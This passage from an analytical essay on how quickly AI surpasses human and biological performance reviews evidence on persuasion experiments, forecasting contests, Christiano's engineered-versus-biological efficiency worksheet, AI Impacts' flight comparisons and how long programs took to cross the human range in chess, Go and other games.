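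In the fourth experiment, people talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The margin is large, but the decision is very small. The experiment also doesn't test the prediction about self-interest, because people often give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier experiment with a £20 bonus on those grounds. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, points to suicides linked to conversations with chatbots. Those cases are alarming, but they don't show whether AI is better than a skilled and malicious person at persuading people to harm themselves.

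Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is a better test because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about it has no condition on self-interest. The main comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, it uses questions from prediction markets and others that software generates from databases. The models answer before the events happen, so they can't have memorised the results.

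In 2024 the best human forecasters were well ahead of AI. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 on ForecastBench and the general public had 0.121. The best language model scored 0.122 with access to the crowd's forecast and 0.136 without it. Professional forecasters also beat bots in four quarterly contests on the forecasting site Metaculus between mid-2024 and mid-2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* puts their lead at about 11 points in the first contest and 20 in the last. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

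AI caught up sooner on some measures. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models' scores were too close to those of superforecasters to tell statistically who was better.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes even this in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the Institute has to estimate how those people would have done on later questions. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) gives another reason for caution. For its market questions, ForecastBench gives each forecaster the current market price. By 11 August 2026 it had tested 527 forecasters, and none had reliably beaten that price after allowing for the number of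 tests, nor had the typical superforecaster.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, according to the Hindustan Times. The entrants forecast questions such as the price of oil and whether governments would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who is based in Texas, built the winning system alone, spending less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. Shortly before, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning.

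The win is a milestone, but finishing first doesn't show how large the lead is. Luck matters a lot in a contest of about fifty questions, and two people had finished ahead of the best AI in the spring cup. The entrants may not have been the world's best human forecasters, and the questions covered only about four months. On ForecastBench, AI has not been shown to outperform superforecasters.

So Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would stop near the human level holds for now. But it is too early to tell whether a system that has only just reached that level will stop there.

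### How much better could a forecaster be?

We can't tell from the scores alone how much better a forecaster could do. If the true chances on every question were about 11% or 89%, a perfect forecaster would average roughly 0.096, which is what superforecasters scored in 2024. If a perfect forecaster could have been nearly certain of every answer, the same score would leave a lot of room for improvement.

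Daniel Reeves thinks the ceiling on forecasting skill is low. In a 2010 paper, he and his co-authors found that prediction markets had only 3% less error than simple statistical models on sports results and 6% less on film takings. Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is a misleading example because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, so that people will watch. World events have no such rules. On Metaculus, professionals beat someone who always says 50% by 0.13 Brier points, about three times the gain that markets achieved in sport.

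Alexander then makes three guesses about how good the best possible forecaster could be. His scale puts an average person at 0, a professional superforecaster at about 35 and perfect foresight at 100. If AI could improve on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, it would reach 56. If it could beat Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, by as much as Samotsvety beat earlier superforecasters, it would reach 65. His third guess is 85, based on a comparison with chess, where programs can now give a grandmaster more than two pawns' advantage and still win.

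Alexander also works out what those scores would mean in practice. If a prediction market gave a 50% chance to an event that was in fact going to happen, forecasters with those scores would on average say 54%, 56% and 62%. The arithmetic is rough, and he admits that he relied on AI for some of it. But two people could agree on these facts and still disagree about the headroom, because a score of 85 is far above any human's, while a forecast of 62% doesn't sound like superhuman knowledge of the future.

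Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. He estimated in an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that AI was gaining 0.9 points a month. At that pace, it should be clear within about two years whether this will happen.

### What a small lead is worth

A forecaster can profit from a small advantage. Someone with a 54% chance of winning an even-money bet is barely better off than someone tossing a coin, but has about a 76% chance of being in profit after 100 separate bets of the same size, and about a 99% chance after 1,000. A person might need hours to research each bet, but an AI can research hundreds in a week.

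One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. People whose bots lost money are less likely to talk about it, so this is poor evidence of what a typical AI forecaster would earn. The developer told Alexander that he couldn't multiply his money by the same amount again, because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. This illustrates Grace's point that an AI can keep beating people at contests, but the total prize doesn't grow.

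Repetition matters in persuasion too, because an AI company can run millions of conversations at once, while a world champion debater can hold only one good conversation at a time. An average shift of a few points could decide a close election. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that few people outside a paid experiment will spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot. A campaign may gain more by reaching more voters than by persuading each one slightly better. It would also have to reach them near polling day, before the effect faded.

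### Tasks that people don't attempt

Headroom in an existing task may also be the wrong thing to measure. By 1900, breeders had little room left to make horses faster, but engineers could still make transport faster by building cars.

Some tasks may go undone only because experts cost too much. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether Americans would catch half as many colds and similar infections by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and put the chance at 7%. Preseen's system said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said between 5% and 10%. As far as anyone can tell, the AI was no more accurate than the expert, but almost nobody would have hired a team of experts to answer that question.

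People can also mistake their own limit for the limit of the task. Biologists spent decades trying to predict the shapes of proteins. According to *AI is not normal technology*, accuracy had levelled off at about 40% before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. During the plateau, an observer could have concluded that no method would do better. Other plateaus may reflect real limits, because an election result follows from the polls far less reliably than a protein's shape follows from its chemistry.

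Some of the most useful forecasts are still difficult for AI. A government considering a new law needs to know what will happen if it passes the law and what will happen if it doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts consulted for the post thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

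### People with tools

Grace also argues that most comparisons between people and AI are unfair to people, because people can use AI too. An AI that makes pictures would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist using one of the new image generators in late 2022. She expects a machine working alone to keep some advantage, because it can connect every step to the final goal and doesn't lose time passing work back and forth. Those savings matter in a rapid exchange, but much less in a large, one-time decision.

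Narayanan and Kapoor go further and see no useful meaning of "intelligence" that would rank AI above a person using AI. *AI is not normal technology* objects that this is true by definition, since every improvement in AI also improves the team. A more informative question is whether the person still adds anything. In chess, a human working with a program could once beat the program alone, but by about 2013 the human no longer added anything.

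The experiments on persuasion provide little evidence about this. Hackenburg and colleagues stopped everyone from copying and pasting so that the human persuaders wouldn't use AI-written text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. Debaters with a file of prepared answers might have closed part of the gap with the AI. If they could have pasted in replies from an AI, they would probably have closed most of it, but the AI would then have done most of the persuading.

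Human forecasters still seem to have something to contribute. Many already use AI for research. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, treats his firm's system like another professional he can consult. People can also gather information that isn't online, for example by telephoning an official or visiting a town before an election. Riviere believes that human judgement still has an advantage on questions about events several years away, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

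## How engineered systems compare with what evolution built

The overtaking claim is that engineers soon surpass evolution, so testing it means comparing machines with what evolution built, not only with human skill. Its supporters usually mention calculators, and aeroplanes that fly faster than birds. A fair test also has to include artificial hearts, cameras and robot arms, which engineers have worked on for decades and which are still worse in several ways than living hearts, eyes and arms.

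### An informal worksheet

The best-known attempt at such a test is an unsigned, undated worksheet of about eight pages. Scott Alexander reprinted its table in *Biological Anchors* (2022) and, in the caption, credited the document to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. The worksheet cites a news story from August 2018, and the foundation Open Philanthropy drew on it for a 2020 report, so Christiano probably wrote it between those dates.

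He found that human-made devices typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as their biological counterparts for the same performance, and he thought that manufacturing costs differed by a further factor of 100 to 10,000. He had expected the gap to be larger and to vary more from one device to another.

| Device | Measure | Compared with biology |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | energy used | 1,000 times worse |
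| Artificial heart | energy used | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Solar panel | share of sunlight captured | 10 times better |
| Solar panel | time to repay its cost | 10,000 times worse |
| Chemical energy storage | time to repay its cost | 100 times worse |
| V100 computer chip | computation per watt | 10 to 100 times worse |
| V100 computer chip | energy cost of manufacture | 10,000 times worse |
| Photodetector | performance for its power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
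| Locomotion | energy used | 100 times worse |

How solar panels compare with plants depends heavily on the measure. A panel converts more of the sunlight that hits it into useful energy than a leaf does. But panels cost about $1 per watt, and Christiano converts money into energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so each watt of panel is equivalent to 20 kilowatt-hours. Producing that much energy takes 20,000 hours of full sun, or 4,000 days at five hours a day. The fastest-growing water plants double in about half a day, roughly 8,000 times faster.

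### How reliable are the estimates?

Christiano presents these numbers as rough, and some are rougher than the table suggests. He compares a dialysis machine, which averages about 170 watts over the week, with kidneys, which he guesses use 0.5 watts because they make up about 0.5% of the body's mass. The same method would give the brain, at 2% of body mass, less than 2 watts instead of 20. Kidneys actually use roughly 8% of a resting body's energy, or about 6 watts, which reduces the gap from 340 times to under 30. But dialysis does only part of the kidneys' work, and a machine that did all of it would need more power.

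For photodetectors, he multiplies together the eye's advantages over a 2003 camera sensor in power, speed and precision. Each measurement reflects the eye's best performance. The figure for sharpness, for example, comes from the centre of the visual field, while most of what we see is much blurrier. He lowers his estimate to allow for this, but he chooses the amount by judgement alone.

Other entries in the table don't match the calculations behind them. By Christiano's arithmetic, a plant that turns electricity into liquefied gas needs about 20,000 hours to store as much energy as was used to build it, and a liver storing fat needs about 12. The ratio is about 1,700, but the table gives 100. He also treats a standard panel of 60 solar cells, each 156 millimetres square, as ten square metres, when it covers about one and a half. Leaves are therefore about 350 times lighter than panels for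 the same area, not 50 times as he has it. The entry for locomotion has no calculation, only a list of things to look up. One note there compares a 20-kilogram robot arm that lifts 5 kilograms with a 4-kilogram human arm that lifts 20, which makes the human arm 20 times stronger for its weight.

More generally, the price of a chip or a dialysis machine includes salaries, patents and profit, while the worksheet prices an organ only by the energy in its tissue. Christiano thinks this could exaggerate evolution's lead by up to a factor of ten. The method especially favors the brain, which he prices at 2 kilowatt-hours of fat and protein. A newborn's brain can't do an adult's work, and running a 20-watt brain for its first 20 years takes about 3,500 kilowatt-hours.

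The consistency that surprised Christiano is hard to see in his table. Without the entries about manufacturing and payback, the results range from ten times better than biology to 10,000 times worse. The sample also favours moderate gaps. As he points out, a device 100 times less efficient than a natural organ would often be useless to a patient, so nobody invests in it and it is never compared.

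His figures for past progress make a constant gap even less likely. He estimates that computing became about 1,000 times more energy-efficient between 2000 and the V100. Solar panels needed about half a century to become 100 times cheaper, and camera sensors hardly improved between 2003 and 2008. Technologies that improve at such different speeds can't all stay the same distance behind biology, so any agreement between the gaps in 2018 was partly luck. Still, where evolution and engineers both have to economise on energy, engineers are usually behind, often by a factor of ten or more.

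### A chip and a brain

The comparison between a computer chip and a brain bears most directly on AI. Nvidia released the V100, a chip for training and running neural networks, in 2017. Christiano takes it to deliver about 50 teraflops, or 50 trillion arithmetic operations a second, on 300 watts. He puts the brain at 1,000 teraflops on 20 watts. The sum is

V100: 50 ÷ 300 ≈ 0.17 teraflops per watt

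brain: 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 teraflops per watt

which makes the brain 300 times more efficient.

He then cuts the gap to about 30, for several reasons. The V100 moves more data per operation than a simulated brain might need. It stores each number in 16 bits, when 8 would probably be enough for the brain's imprecise signals, and he counts that as a factor of four. And 1,000 teraflops is the top of his range for the brain, which runs from 100 to 1,000 teraflops.

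Nvidia's B200, in wide use in data centres in 2026, is rated at 2,250 teraflops at 16-bit precision and 4,500 at 8-bit, and draws 1,000 watts. Chips rarely reach their ratings in practice. Christiano's figure of 50 teraflops for the V100 is 40% of its rated 125, so the fairest comparison uses 40% of the B200's ratings too.

| Chip and precision | Teraflops per watt | Brain's advantage |
|---|---|---|
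| V100, 16-bit | 0.17 | 300 times |
| B200, 16-bit | 0.9 | 56 times |
| B200, 8-bit | 1.8 | 28 times |

Christiano's corrections would reduce the brain's advantage further. The full factor of ten lowers the 16-bit figure to about 6. The 8-bit figure already includes the change in precision, so only the remaining factor of 2.5 applies, which lowers it to about 11. But counting the power used by the whole machine almost doubles every gap, because a server with eight B200s draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, or nearly 1.8 kilowatts per chip.

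At the same precision, computation per watt rose about fivefold in the seven years between the two chips' launches. Christiano had estimated earlier progress at tenfold every five years, which would have given a 25-fold gain over the same period. Engineers are still catching up with the brain, but more slowly than before.

These ratios are no more reliable than the estimate of the brain's computing power, and nobody knows that figure well. Alexander reports that Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, put it between 10 and 100,000 teraflops. At the low estimate, the B200 is already almost twice as efficient as a brain, while at the high estimate the brain is more than 5,000 times as efficient as the B200.

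One B200 chip's total output is about 900 teraflops in practice, nearly the figure Christiano uses for a whole brain. Running it takes about 15 cents' worth of electricity an hour.

### What the comparison did to a forecast

The worksheet influenced a 2020 estimate by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, of when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She took the brain's computing power to be about 1,000 teraflops and assumed that a machine would need ten times as much to do the same work, partly because devices in the worksheet mostly did worse than biology.

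Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* describes a second use of the same evidence. Cotra's lowest-compute scenario assumed that training an AI takes only as much computation as a child's brain performs while growing up. She thought this was too optimistic, partly because the things people build are generally less efficient than nature's.

A factor of ten matters less to such a forecast than it seems. Cotra assumed the price of computing halves about every two and a half years, so falling prices alone would offset a tenfold increase in cost in about eight years. Larger training budgets and better algorithms would shorten the delay.

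Yudkowsky rejected forecasts of human-level AI based on how much computation the brain uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he wrote, yet nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We don't make that mistake because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. They also use computation differently, but we understand that difference much less well, so comparing their computation seems more reasonable than it is. Alexander adds the example of telescopes, which form images in the same way as the eye but differ from it by so many orders of magnitude that we can learn little from the eye about what a telescope needs.

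This is a good objection to using biology to predict dates for AI, but it also weakens the argument from overtaken abilities, which makes the same kind of inference. If we can't estimate how much computation a thinking machine needs from how engineered systems compare with eyes and kidneys, we also can't predict how soon one will surpass us from how they compare with wings.

### Two animals and ten aircraft

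Flight is the best-studied case, and its many measurements make it easier to judge than a table of guesses. AI Impacts (2020) compared the energy efficiency of a monarch butterfly and a wandering albatross with that of nine aircraft, and added a tenth aircraft in 2022. It measured efficiency both as the distance flown per unit of energy, in metres per kilojoule, and as that distance multiplied by the flyer's mass, in kilogram-metres per joule (kg·m/J). The second measure is how far one joule carries one kilogram.

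| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.02–0.06 | 0.08–0.18 |
| P-51 Mustang | 0.25–0.50 | 0.07–0.09 |
| *Spirit of Butt's Farm* (model aeroplane) | 0.09–0.16 | 32 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.002 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (solar-powered) | 111.7 | 1,490 |

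The original version, *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), found natural flight more efficient than engineered flight on both measures. *Flights of wonder*, AI Impacts' announcement of the results, summed them up as "Evolution mostly won." In mass times distance per joule (kg·m/J), the albatross was two to eight times better than the Boeing 747. The butterfly flew 3,000 to 20,000 times as far on a kilojoule as the best machine, a model aeroplane that had crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel.

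All the original scores in kg·m/J were within a factor of about 100 of one another, and AI Impacts suspected a natural reason for such a narrow band. Basic physics supplies one. An aircraft's glide ratio R is the distance it travels forward for each metre it sinks without power. In level flight, the drag on it equals its weight divided by R. If a share η of the stored energy ends up pushing the aircraft forward, then

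mass × distance ÷ energy = η × R ÷ g,

where g, the acceleration due to gravity, is 9.8 metres per second squared. A 747 has a glide ratio of about 17 and turns roughly a third of its fuel energy into useful thrust. The formula gives 0.33 × 17 ÷ 9.8 ≈ 0.6, in the middle of AI Impacts' range. Even a perfect motor in one of the best gliders ever built, with a glide ratio of about 70, would score only 7. Headroom on this measure is small for birds and engineers alike.

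The formula also explains the albatross's lead. The bird's glide ratio is a little over 20 and its muscles turn perhaps a fifth of its food energy into work, so by flapping alone it would score about 0.4, no better than a 747. Much of the rest of its score comes from the wind. An albatross gains energy by swooping between the slow air near the waves and the faster air above, and AI Impacts counted only the energy from the bird's own body. An airliner gets nearly all its energy from the fuel it burns.

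### The plane that reversed the result

In October 2022 AI Impacts added the Zephyr S, an uncrewed solar-powered plane that weighs 75 kilograms and can stay up for weeks. Its score of 111.7 kg·m/J is about 50 times the albatross's, so AI Impacts changed its verdict and now rates engineers ahead of evolution on this measure.

By the formula, a score of 111.7 requires a glide ratio of at least 1,095. No aircraft comes close, so the calculation must have left out most of the energy. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) assumes that a single battery charge powered the entire flight. The plane's 24 kilograms of batteries hold 10.4 kilowatt-hours, or about 37,600 kilojoules. It flew 56,000 kilometres, which gives 56,000,000 metres ÷ 37,600 kilojoules ≈ 1,490 metres per kilojoule.

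Sunlight recharges the plane's batteries each day so that it can fly through the night, according to Airbus' *Zephyr HAPS*. *General Design Considerations for Solar-Electric High-Altitude Long-Endurance Aircraft* (2024) explains that the sun is the only energy source for sustained flight in such planes, and that solar power also drives the propellers directly during the day.

AI Impacts gives the length of the flight as 26 days, but the source it quotes gives 1,500 flight hours, which is about 62 days. The 26 days belong to the previous record. If the plane used one full charge each night, its scores become

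111.7 ÷ 62 ≈ 1.8 kg·m/J

1,490 ÷ 62 ≈ 24 m/kJ.

The first score is within the albatross's range, but it still leaves out the energy the propellers used by day. If they used about as much by day as by night, the score halves to 0.9, just above the best figure for a 747.

With all the energy counted, the Zephyr is a very good aeroplane but not an extraordinary one, and the evidence no longer supports a 50-fold lead for either side. Sunlight could be left out of the plane's energy use, as wind is left out of the bird's, but then a solar plane that lands with full batteries has used no energy and its score is infinite. Counting a single battery charge, as the original figure does, is an arbitrary choice between counting none of the sunlight and counting all of it.

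### The butterfly's lead

In AI Impacts' updated comparison, evolution is still ahead on distance alone. The monarch flies roughly 200 times as far per kilojoule as the Zephyr, or nearly 15,000 times as far if a full charge is counted for each night. The larger figure is within the range of the original comparison.

Most of the butterfly's lead comes from its small size. Distance per unit of energy equals the mass-based score divided by mass, and the 600-milligram butterfly is 125,000 times lighter than the Zephyr. The 747 comes last in the table because it weighs hundreds of tonnes, though it uses less energy than the butterfly to move each kilogram the same distance. A dandelion seed would rank first on this measure because it uses no fuel.

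The figures for the butterfly are also uncertain. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) calls them very rough estimates from "confusing information". *Flights of wonder* describes one method from 1979, in which researchers stuck plasticine to dead butterflies to restore their weight and balance, threw them across a room and measured the glides without obvious problems.

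Wind also affects the estimates for monarchs, because soaring uses much less fat than flapping. Journey North's *How Much Fuel Do Monarchs Burn?* reports that in experiments by the biologist David Gibo, monarchs with 140 milligrams of fat ran out after 44 hours of flapping. By its figures, the same fat would last 1,060 hours without flapping, 24 times as long. AI Impacts' lower estimate for the butterfly assumes that it flaps half the time, and its upper estimate assumes more soaring.

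The choice of flyers also affects whether animals or machines come out ahead. AI Impacts picked its cases informally. It started with the albatross, the monarch and the 747, then looked for machines built to save fuel, including a pedal-powered craft that had crossed the English Channel. It added the Zephyr because the plane stood out as very efficient. Nobody made a similar search for more animals. If one side has ten entries and the other has two, the best performer will usually come from the larger group, even when neither side has a real advantage.

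### Where machines won early

The Wright brothers' first powered aeroplane was about a fiftieth as efficient as the albatross at moving mass over distance, measured in kg·m/J. But when it first flew, in December 1903, it weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot, while the heaviest flying birds alive weigh about 20. Engineers therefore overtook living birds on weight with their first successful powered flight. Overtaking them on speed took until 1923, when the air speed record passed the roughly 390 kilometres an hour that a peregrine falcon can reach in a dive.

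In arithmetic, the first electronic machines won by far more. ENIAC, which its builders completed in 1945, added ten-digit numbers 5,000 times a second. A person needs perhaps ten seconds for one such sum. ENIAC even used less energy for each sum, although it filled a room and drew about 150 kilowatts:

ENIAC: 150,000 watts ÷ 5,000 sums a second = 30 joules per sum

person: 20 watts × 10 seconds = 200 joules per sum.

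How a V100 chip compares with a human brain depends on what counts as an operation. The brain is far more efficient if we count every signal between neurons, but the V100 is hundreds of trillions of times faster if we count only the sums a person can finish and report.

Machines tend to surpass animals early where engineers can use more fuel, higher temperatures and stronger materials than animals can. An animal has to find its own food, grow from a single cell and repair itself, all at temperatures that proteins can survive. A jet engine has none of these constraints, because a factory builds it, mechanics repair it and an airline buys the fuel. These advantages help very little when machines are judged by how much they can do with a limited amount of energy.

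The comparison also depends on what evolution selected for. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on Christiano's views, reports his argument that a feature improves steadily when somebody is trying to improve it, but can change very fast when nobody is. Selection has worked on the energy efficiency of flight for as long as animals have flown, because wasting energy can starve an animal. It never favored birds that could lift cars or apes that could add ten-digit numbers, so early machines had little to surpass in those abilities.

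### Choosing the dimension afterwards

People usually decide which dimension, meaning which measurable ability, was the right one to compare after machines have won on it. This weakens a common defence of the overtaking claim against awkward cases, which is that engineers overtake biology quickly once they have identified the right dimension, because engineers will always appear to win if only their victories count. Under that defence, speed and load were the right dimensions for aeroplanes, and energy efficiency was the wrong one.

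The starting date is just as flexible. Leonardo da Vinci drew flying machines in the late 1400s. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley sketched an aircraft with fixed wings and a separate means of propulsion, the basic plan of a modern aeroplane. The Wrights tested their first glider in 1900. Engineers therefore took 400 years, about 100, or three to achieve powered flight, depending on when we say they "identified" flight.

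To avoid this, someone has to choose the dimensions before measuring anything. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) proposed to do so and lists 32 candidates, including jumping, detecting sound, adhesiveness, toxicity and liver function. For each, the project would record how long engineers took to reach half of evolution's best performance, to match it and to double it. It would also record how efficient the first machine to match evolution was, and how much later a more efficient one appeared. The page has no results, but these are the right questions because they distinguish matching evolution's performance from doing so efficiently.

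Even a list like this leaves out some of evolution's best work, because it covers only problems that engineers have attempted or can at least define. Christiano notes that nobody understands many of the liver's functions well enough to copy them, and worries that this is most likely to be true of the hardest things biology does. Growing from a seed, healing a wound and living on grass aren't on the list, and engineers have nothing close to a general solution for any of them. A list of things that only machines do would be just as one-sided, since no animal has evolved a way to reach orbit or send a radio message.

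People have long criticised machines for being narrow. *Machine Evolution* quotes a passage from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) that calls machines' strength and accuracy "superhuman" within their own sphere but adds that an animal copes better with emergencies. No aeroplane can land on a twig, catch a mouse and lay an egg, as some birds can, but airlines don't need those abilities. How much the missing abilities matter depends on the buyer, and one who wants a general replacement for a human worker will need far more of them than an airline does.

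### Which kind of dimension is intelligence?

Two properties seem to predict reasonably well, without knowledge of the results, which abilities machines surpass early. Machines win sooner when engineers can increase performance by using more energy and material, and when natural selection did little to improve the ability.

Much intellectual work, such as mathematics and programming, is too recent for natural selection to have shaped the brain for it. Developers can also supply a machine with as much power as millions of brains use, and larger neural networks do better on most tests. Such work therefore resembles carrying loads and moving fast, where machines have overtaken animals. A machine could surpass the best mathematicians while still using far more energy than they do.

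Other parts of intelligence look more like the efficiency of flight. A robot that walks through a cluttered kitchen and picks up an egg needs sight, balance and touch, which natural selection has had far longer to improve. The robot also has to carry its own battery, so it can't use a megawatt of computing unless it has a fast connection to a data centre. For such tasks, the worksheet's pessimistic figures are a better guide than the success of ENIAC.

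The comparison with load and speed is still uncertain for some of the most valuable work. Engineers could measure a plane's speed with a stopwatch, and they knew that a more powerful engine would increase it. Nobody has an equally good measure of scientific judgement or the ability to run a company, and it is less clear how much either improves with more computing power. Human brains also grew several times larger than those of our ape ancestors, so natural selection evidently favoured some kinds of general intelligence, even if it never favoured skill at algebra.

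The history of aircraft and computer chips is even less useful for estimating how fast AI might move through the range of human ability. The first aeroplane was already heavier than any living bird, so planes never progressed gradually through the range of bird weights. Chess programs, by contrast, took decades to progress from the level of weak human players to that of the best.

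## How long machines took to cross the human range in single tasks

AI Impacts has worked out crossing times for six tasks: chess, Go, English draughts, the video game StarCraft, labelling photographs and diagnosing an eye disease. For each, it looked for the first program, the first to match a beginner, the first to match the best people, and any later gains. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project on the same question, applied the method to limit hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes.

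| Task | Human milestones | Years to reach the lower one | Years between them | Years of further gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | rating of 800; record rating of 2,882 | about 0 | about 49 (1957–2006) | 14 |
| Go | beginner; top-ranked player | under 19 | over 30 (before 1987–2017) | 3 |
| English draughts | beginner; world champion | about 4 | about 38 (1956–1994) | 13, to perfect play |
| StarCraft | new player; strong professional | about 0 | 20 (1998–2018) | 2 |
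| ImageNet photographs | untrained person; trained person | 14 or more | 3 (2012–2015) | 5 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | none; average eye specialist | started just below specialists | 20 (1996–2016) | not given |
| Limit hold 'em | above-average player; unbeatable play | 14 or more | 18 (1997–2015) | not given |

AI Impacts gives totals of 21 years for StarCraft, about ten for retinopathy and, in one place, 11 for the further gains in chess. These totals don't match its own dates, and the table follows the dates.

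### Chess at 42 points a year

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts the clock in 1957, the year of the first complete chess program. The program's rating of about 800, a beginner's level, comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who doesn't appear to give a source. The end date is firmer. In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, which drew on thousands of games between programs. No person has had a rating above 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. The average pace was therefore

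(2,882 − 800) ÷ 49 ≈ 42 points a year.

At a gain of 42 points a year, each year's best program would have an expected score of only 56% against the previous year's. But someone who could take nine points out of ten from the best program would lose nine out of ten to the best program about 18 years later. Crossing the whole human range took much longer than that because chess players differ so much in skill.

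The pace also varied. The association's list begins in 1984 and ends in 2023.

| Period | Best program's rating | Points gained a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1984 | 800 to 1,631 | 31 |
| 1984–1993 | 1,631 to 2,235 | 67 |
| 1993–2006 | 2,235 to 2,902 | 51 |
| 2006–2020 | 2,902 to 3,573 | 48 |
| 2020–2023 | 3,573 to 3,586 | 4 |

An average chess player has a rating of about 1,500 and a professional about 2,200. Programs had passed the average player by 1984, so they took at least 22 years to go from that level to the top. Even the step from professional to champion took 13 years. This is strong evidence against a quick crossing in chess, and it doesn't depend on Moravec's graph.

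### Computers, effort and starting dates

Much of this progress came from faster computers. The leading program of 1984 ran on a 4-megahertz chip and Rybka on a 1,200-megahertz one. In games like chess, each doubling of computing power tends to add a roughly similar number of rating points, so steady gains depended partly on exponential growth in computer speed. The association's choice of equipment also mattered. Between 2007 and 2008 the top rating jumped by 303 points when a new version of Rybka ran on a much faster computer. Over the next five years, on the same model of computer, it rose by only three.

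Crossing time also depends on how many people work on the problem and how much they spend. IBM's purpose-built machine Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, nine years before Rybka passed the human record on an ordinary computer. This suggests that money can shorten a crossing by years, though one match doesn't prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player.

The starting dates are often the weakest part of the record, because few people measured bad programs carefully. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* dates beginner level to about 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated his program on television. Part of its evidence is a story that IBM's share price rose by fifteen points after shareholders saw the program. AI Impacts calls this evidence weak and describes its draughts data as somewhat unreliable. It also gives a separate count of 42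 years, which starts from a 1952 program.

The date when machines passed the best human draughts player is also uncertain. Chinook became world champion in 1994 without ever having beaten Marion Tinsley in a match. Their first six games that year were draws, and Tinsley then withdrew because he had cancer.

In poker, the choice of end date adds several years to the time machines took to cross the human range. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts 18 years, from Loki, a 1997 program that played better than average, to Cepheus, which became unbeatable at limit hold 'em in 2015. But unbeatable play is a much stricter standard than beating the best people. An earlier program, Polaris, beat a team of six professionals about a decade after Loki.

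### AlphaGo and the choice of clock

In 2016 Alexander used Go as an example of machines crossing the human range suddenly, while AI Impacts puts the crossing at more than 30 years. Both descriptions fit the history of computer Go.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first Go program to 1968 and finds that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. Progress after that was slow. In 2013 the program Crazy Stone beat a leading professional, but only with a four-stone head start. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, without a head start in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, who was then top of the world rankings.

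| Start of the clock | Time until AlphaGo beat Ke Jie |
|---|---|
| First Go program, 1968 | 49 years |
| Programs better than beginners, 1987 at the latest | at least 30 years |
| Crazy Stone beats a professional with four stones, 2013 | 4 years |
| AlphaGo beats Fan Hui, 2015 | 19 months |

Go programs went from beating professionals to the top of the human range in 19 months, which is surprisingly fast compared with the 13 years chess programs took to get from professional to champion. But the crossing claim covers the whole distance from ordinary to exceptional ability, and Go programs spent most of their 30 years on the earlier part of it. DeepMind's spending also explains some of the jump, since AlphaGo had far more computing power than earlier Go programs, along with better methods.

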